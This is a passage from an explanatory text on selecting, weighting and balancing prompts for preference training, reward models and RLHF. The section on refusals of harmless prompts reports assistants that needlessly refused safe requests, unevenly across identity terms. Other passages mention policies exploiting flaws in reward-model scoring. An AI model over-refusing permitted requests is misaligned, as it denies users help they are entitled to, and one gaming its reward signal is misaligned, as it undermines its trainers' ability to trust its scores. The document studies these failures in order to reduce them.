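Low-quality prompts are only part of what RIP removes, however. By these figures, the original set contained about 4,580 low-quality prompts and the filtered set about 400. RIP discarded 15,462 prompts, so only about 27% of them were low-quality by this definition. The true share may be higher, because the two models sometimes gave poor prompts a middling rating. Even so, the filter probably discarded thousands of usable prompts. That is a reasonable trade for a better average score when the discarded prompts resemble those that remain, but the filtered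 set may have no prompts similar to the discarded ones about crises and irreversible actions.

Hard prompts may also be worth labelling even if they are inefficient to learn from. Xiao and colleagues found that training on the hardest quarter of their prompts still improved every model they tested. They measured success by general quality per prompt, but a developer with 1,000 dangerous agent tasks wants fewer failures on those tasks and has no easier substitutes.

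### Selecting for value inside fixed quotas

A compromise is to use value scores only to choose among prompts in the same stratum, so that they cannot change how many labels each stratum gets:

1. Set the quota for each stratum by stakes, as before.
2. Remove prompts that contain no request or situation to respond to. In high-stakes strata, have a person check each removal.
3. Fill half of each quota at random.
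4. Fill the other half with the highest-scoring remaining prompts in that stratum, skipping near-duplicates.
5. For every selected prompt, generate varied responses and choose a pair that probably differs in quality.

In the harm-weighted allocation, people label all crisis prompts and agent tasks, so steps 3 and 4 affect only ordinary requests and professional advice. A mistaken score also does the least damage in those strata, because so many similar prompts remain.

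Pre-PPO comes close to this design. Shen and colleagues noticed that scores had different distributions in different domains, such as coding and creative writing, so they normalised scores within each domain before selecting prompts. This stops a domain from losing most of its prompts just because its scores are generally high. However, it doesn't guarantee each domain a minimum number of prompts, and it groups prompts by domain rather than by how much is at stake.

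Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, describe a more flexible version called DOTA. It groups similar prompts into clusters, generates responses to a few prompts from each, and scores each resulting comparison by

log π(rejected | x) − log π(chosen | x)

A high score means that the assistant still assigns a higher probability to the worse response. DOTA samples more from clusters with high average scores, but adds a bonus for clusters it has rarely sampled. It matched the results of training on the full dataset with about a third of the computation. The bonus keeps DOTA from ignoring a cluster for long, but a small cluster of prompts about crises would still need a quota to guarantee enough labels.

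None of these studies measured failures in rare, high-stakes situations, so the compromise is untested where it matters most. The random half of each quota provides some protection, because the developer can use it to estimate how often the assistant fails in that stratum. The high-scoring half can't contribute to this estimate because it was not drawn at random. For professional advice, the random half contains 2,793 prompts, each with a design weight of about 105. If the assistant fails on 5% of them, the margin of error for the stratum's failure rate is 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if the whole quota were random.

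The developer can also use the random half to test the scores. They can train one copy of the model on the 2,793 random advice prompts and another on the 2,793 high-scoring ones, then compare their failure rates on a separate random sample of advice prompts. If the second copy does no better, the developer can skip scoring and fill the whole quota at random.

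## Training on a deliberately unbalanced sample

Crises make up 25% of the prompts in the harm-weighted sample but 0.05% of the invented log. Agent tasks with irreversible actions make up 5% of the sample and 0.01% of the log. To estimate how often the assistant fails, a developer has to correct for this difference. Fully correcting for it in training would remove the emphasis on rare situations that the harm weighting was meant to add.

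### Estimating figures for the whole log

The standard correction is a formula that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952:

estimated total = Σ y_i / π_i, with the sum running over the sampled prompts

Here y_i is 1 if the assistant failed on prompt i and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the prompt's inclusion probability. Dividing by π_i is the same as multiplying by the design weight. Suppose judges find failures at the rates assumed earlier:

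| Stratum | Labels | Design weight | Failures found | Estimated failures in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 8,414 | 1,153 | 84 | 96,800 |
| Professional advice | 5,586 | 53 | 279 | 14,700 |
| Acute crises | 5,000 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Irreversible agent tasks | 1,000 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

The raw failure rate in the sample is 5.3%, but the weighted estimate for the log is 1.12%. Only prompts chosen at random within each stratum can count towards the estimate.

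Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with an effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn labels that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

For this sample, n_eff is about 8,930, less than half of the 20,000 labels. Kish's formula is a rule of thumb that doesn't account for differences in failure rates between strata. With the rates in the table, the sample is about as precise as 10,000 random labels. Either way, most of the lost precision comes from having only 8,414 labels for 97% of the log. For estimates about crises alone, the sample is far better than a random one because it has 5,000 crisis labels instead of about 10.

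### Choosing weights for training

The developer can put the same weights into the training loss:

L_w(θ) = Σ w_i · ℓ_i(θ) / Σ w_i

where ℓ_i(θ) is the loss on comparison i. The next table gives each stratum's share of the total weight under four schemes:

| Weight on each comparison | Ordinary | Advice | Crises | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 42% | 28% | 25% | 5% |
| Square root of the design weight | 86% | 12% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
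| Design weight | 97% | 2.94% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Design weight × harm weight | 52% | 16% | 27% | 5% |

With full design weights, the loss estimates the average over the log, as it would for a random sample. If the reward model scored the worse response 3 points higher on all 1,000 agent tasks, these errors would add only 0.0003 to the loss, the same amount that two such errors added in the proportional sample. With equal weights, they would add 0.15. The extra labels still help a little under full weighting, because 1,000 varied tasks are more informative than two, but errors on them add almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to correct them.

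To minimise expected harm instead of average loss, the developer can multiply each design weight by the harm weight of its stratum. In the example, this gives weights of 1,153 for an ordinary request, 526 for professional advice, and 1,000 for a crisis or an agent task. These weights are fairly similar because the developer already used the harm weights to choose the sample. Equal weighting is therefore a reasonable default here.

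This weighting would be a poor default for some other samples. The square-root allocation, for example, included only 376 crises, so each would need about 23 times the weight of an ordinary request. Training would then depend heavily on a few hundred judgments, and any mistakes in them would get the same large weight.

### Why weights can lose their effect

Weighting training examples matters most when a model can reduce its errors on some examples only by making more errors on others. A large network may be able to fit every example, which removes this tradeoff.

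Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after enough passes through the data, networks trained with very different class weights made similar predictions. They found the same when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

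The form of the loss helps to explain this. When the chosen response leads by a large margin m, the Bradley–Terry loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 1,153 therefore has the same effect as reducing the lead by about 7 points. If the model can fit all the comparisons, continued training keeps widening the leads, so a 7-point difference matters less and less.

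Removing examples had a more lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton left out part of one class, the networks favoured the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. The developer with the invented log can therefore emphasise crises more dependably by collecting more crisis prompts than by giving a few of them large weights. But if the developer later tries to cancel that emphasis with design weights, some of it may remain after a long training run.

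#### Later findings

Several later papers explain when the effect disappears. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained Byrd and Lipton's observations. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that, for a simplified, linearised kind of network, the weighted and unweighted versions make nearly the same predictions once training has almost eliminated the loss. According to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), the earlier failures all involved losses with an exponential tail. The Bradley–Terry loss also has an exponential tail.

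Stopping training early preserves the effect of loss weights. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without loss weights, the network learned to separate the common digits by step 40 but could not tell the rare ones apart until about step 183. With them, it had progressed evenly on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without loss weights eventually reaches the same result, and the weights change only the order of learning.

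Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) also restored some of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not.

Preference training usually stops early enough for weights to matter. BERT's predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, when developers usually made only 3 or 4. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, trained its reward model in a single pass over 82,000 comparisons and found no improvement from longer training. But none of these weighting studies used preference data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), a paper on weighting when developers retrain only a network's last layer, also cites evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. A developer should therefore test the weights on a model close to the final size, and compare failure rates in each stratum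 with and without them.

### Training for the worst group

Fixed weights correct for the size of a group but not for how hard it is to learn. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adjust the weights during training instead. Their method minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

minimise over π: max over g of L_g(π)

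where π is the assistant and L_g is its average loss on group g in direct preference optimisation or a similar method. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a comparison at random, and note its group g.
2. Multiply the group's weight, α_g, by exp(η · ℓ · N/N_g). Here ℓ is the loss on the comparison, N_g is the size of the group, N is the size of the dataset, and η sets how fast the weights change.
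3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the assistant on this comparison, with the gradient multiplied by α_g · N/N_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight. The factor N/N_g compensates small groups for coming up less often in step 1.

In simulations with two groups, this gave a lower worst-group loss than weighting by group size. The advantage was largest when the groups differed in both size and preferences. The team then trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries where the model did worst, and both the highest loss and the lowest accuracy among the five countries improved.

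#### The cost to the average

Ramesh and colleagues warn that the objective may be too conservative and could reduce average performance. They propose a parameter that blends the worst-group loss with the average loss, but leave open how to set it.

Worst-group training could do a lot of harm in the invented log. Suppose it lowers the failure rate on agent tasks from 20% to 15% but raises it on ordinary requests from 1% to 2%. The assistant then fails on 50 fewer agent tasks and 97,000 more ordinary requests. Even if each agent failure does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, total harm rises by the equivalent of 47,000 ordinary failures.

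The group with the highest loss may also be the one where judges disagree most. If judges split 70–30 on every comparison in a group, no model can get that group's average loss below 0.61. With a 90–10 split, the minimum is 0.33. The algorithm could keep giving weight to the 70–30 group long after the model had learned all it could from those judgments. If that group contained questions of taste and the 90–10 group contained crises, the crises would get less weight as a result.

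Worst-group training makes more sense when failures in every group are about equally serious, as in the survey experiment. When some groups' failures are more serious than others', harm weights are a better starting point, and the developer can raise the weight of a group whose failure rate remains unacceptable.

### Refusals of harmless prompts

Oversampling dangerous situations can also make an assistant too cautious. Chehbouni and colleagues observed this when they trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on different parts of HH-RLHF, whose "harmless" portion consists of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. They chose these older models because none had undergone extensive safety training.

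One copy of each model trained only on the helpful portion, and another on the full dataset. For a third copy, the team removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains both unsafe prompts and safe ones that a model might wrongly refuse:

| Model and training data | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
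|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large, full | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-2 Large, filtered | 49.2% | 23.2% |
| Pythia, helpful only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, full | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| Pythia, filtered | 39.3% | 17.2% |
| OPT, helpful only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT, full | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| OPT, filtered | 59.3% | 21.4% |

In a second test, the team inserted different identity terms into the same set of prompts. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those with the word "Hispanic". It refused 20% of those with "older" and 30% of those with "young". These differences broadly matched how unevenly the terms appeared across the dataset's two portions.

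Removing the identity terms reduced needless refusals in two of the three models, but it also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three. In GPT-2 Large, the gap between the refusal rates for safe and unsafe prompts was 27.5 points before filtering and 26 points after. So the filtered model refused less often but was no better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

The prompts are only part of the explanation. Many of the responses that crowdworkers preferred were confused or apologetic, and the models learned to imitate them. The team detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the responses counted as refusals were failures to understand the question. Current models are far more capable than these three, so the size of the effect may be very different today.

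#### Pairing risky prompts with look-alikes

The same problem could arise in the invented log. Suppose the word "pills" appears in 40% of crises, 2% of requests for professional advice and 0.1% of ordinary requests. About 11% of the messages that mention pills in the log come from people in crisis, compared with 94% in the harm-weighted sample. An assistant trained on that sample could learn to treat every mention of pills as an emergency, because doing so would usually be right in training, even though it would be wrong for most such messages in use.

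The remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble the risky ones. Adding about 1,880 messages that mention pills but come from people who are not in crisis would lower the share of crises among the sample's pill-related messages from 94% to 50%. Many such harmless prompts may already be available from the search for crises described earlier, in which people checked the 8,000 highest-scoring prompts and found that 5,200 were false alarms.

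If a harmless look-alike prompt comes with two helpful answers, comparing them doesn't teach the reward model to penalise needless refusals, so one of the two responses should be overcautious. For example, it could give a pharmacist a helpline number instead of the dose they asked for. For agent tasks, the developer can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail that makes an action dangerous, such as two requests to delete the same folder, with only one including the owner's approval. The same identity terms should likewise appear in both harmless and harmful requests.

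Chehbouni and colleagues did not test this remedy, and equal numbers of risky and harmless examples don't guarantee a good result. The pilot experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins* used 80 of each, and two models still stopped using a tool for harmless requests. A developer could train versions of a model with one, two and four harmless look-alikes per risky prompt and measure how often each version refuses risky and harmless prompts.

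Developers should also measure needless refusals on a random sample of ordinary traffic. If the assistant needlessly refuses 0.1% of ordinary requests, the log will contain 9,700 such refusals, almost twice the number of crises.

### Prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation uses one set of prompts, but RLHF with a separate reward model uses a labelled set to train the reward model and a second set to then train the assistant. Broadening only one of these two sets may bring little benefit or make the assistant worse.

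#### Broadening only the labelled set

Suppose the reward model is trained on the harm-weighted sample, but the assistant is trained on 31,000 random prompts from the log, the number used for InstructGPT. Those would include about 16 crises and 3 agent tasks with irreversible actions. The reward model might score responses in such situations accurately, but the assistant would rarely receive those scores. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, the reward model scores only the assistant's own responses to prompts in the reinforcement learning set. Any improvement in other situations has to carry over from those prompts.

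This is easy to fix because the reinforcement learning set needs no human labels. The developer can reuse the labelled prompts about crises and agent tasks, and add similar unlabelled ones. Repeating a prompt is also less wasteful at this stage, since the assistant writes new responses each time.

#### Broadening only the reinforcement learning set

The opposite mistake, training the assistant on prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on, is more dangerous because the assistant learns from scores that may be wrong. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that such prompts often made reinforcement learning unstable and sometimes caused it to collapse. It therefore used only prompts from the reward model's own dataset, and removed those about mathematics and competitive programming, where the reward model's scores were less reliable than automatic checks. Leaving the maths prompts in had lowered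 the score on a competition test by 2%. Larger reward models scored unfamiliar responses more reliably.

Shen and colleagues had similar trouble when they added their five million prompts. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined, and responses that the reward model scored higher were more likely to be exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Unfamiliar prompts may not have been the cause, since poor prompts or a weak reward model could have had the same effect. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, puts training against a learned reward model last, which gives the assistant less time to exploit such flaws.

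Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derived an upper limit on the error from such a mismatch. For rewards between 0 and 1,

error in average reward ≤ C_prompt · C_pol · √(mean squared error on the labelled distribution)

C_pol measures how far the assistant's responses have moved from those that people judged. C_prompt measures the mismatch between the two sets of prompts:

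C_prompt = √(Σ ρ(x)² / ρ_label(x)), with the sum running over all prompts

Here ρ_label(x) is a prompt's share of the labelled set, and ρ(x) is its share of the prompts on which the assistant trains. The next table applies this to the strata of the invented log, assuming that the prompts within each stratum have the same mix in both sets:

| Labelled prompts | Reinforcement learning prompts | C_prompt |
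|---|---|---|
| Harm-weighted | Harm-weighted | 1 |
| Harm-weighted | Proportional to the log | 1.5 |
| Proportional to the log | Harm-weighted | 12.4 |
| No agent tasks | Some agent tasks | Infinite |

If the reward model's typical error is 0.1 and C_pol is 1, the limit is 0.15 in the second row and 1.24 in the third. The third-row limit is larger than any possible error, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst-case limits, and a reward model that generalises well could do much better. They also apply only to the accuracy of the scores, so the low limit in the second row does not mean the assistant has had enough practice with crises.

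Before adding a new situation, such as payment requests, to the reinforcement learning set, the developer can have people choose the better response in each of 100 pairs from that situation and check how often the reward model agrees. If it agrees on only 55 pairs, its scores are little better than chance, and it needs more labelled payment prompts before the assistant trains on payment requests.
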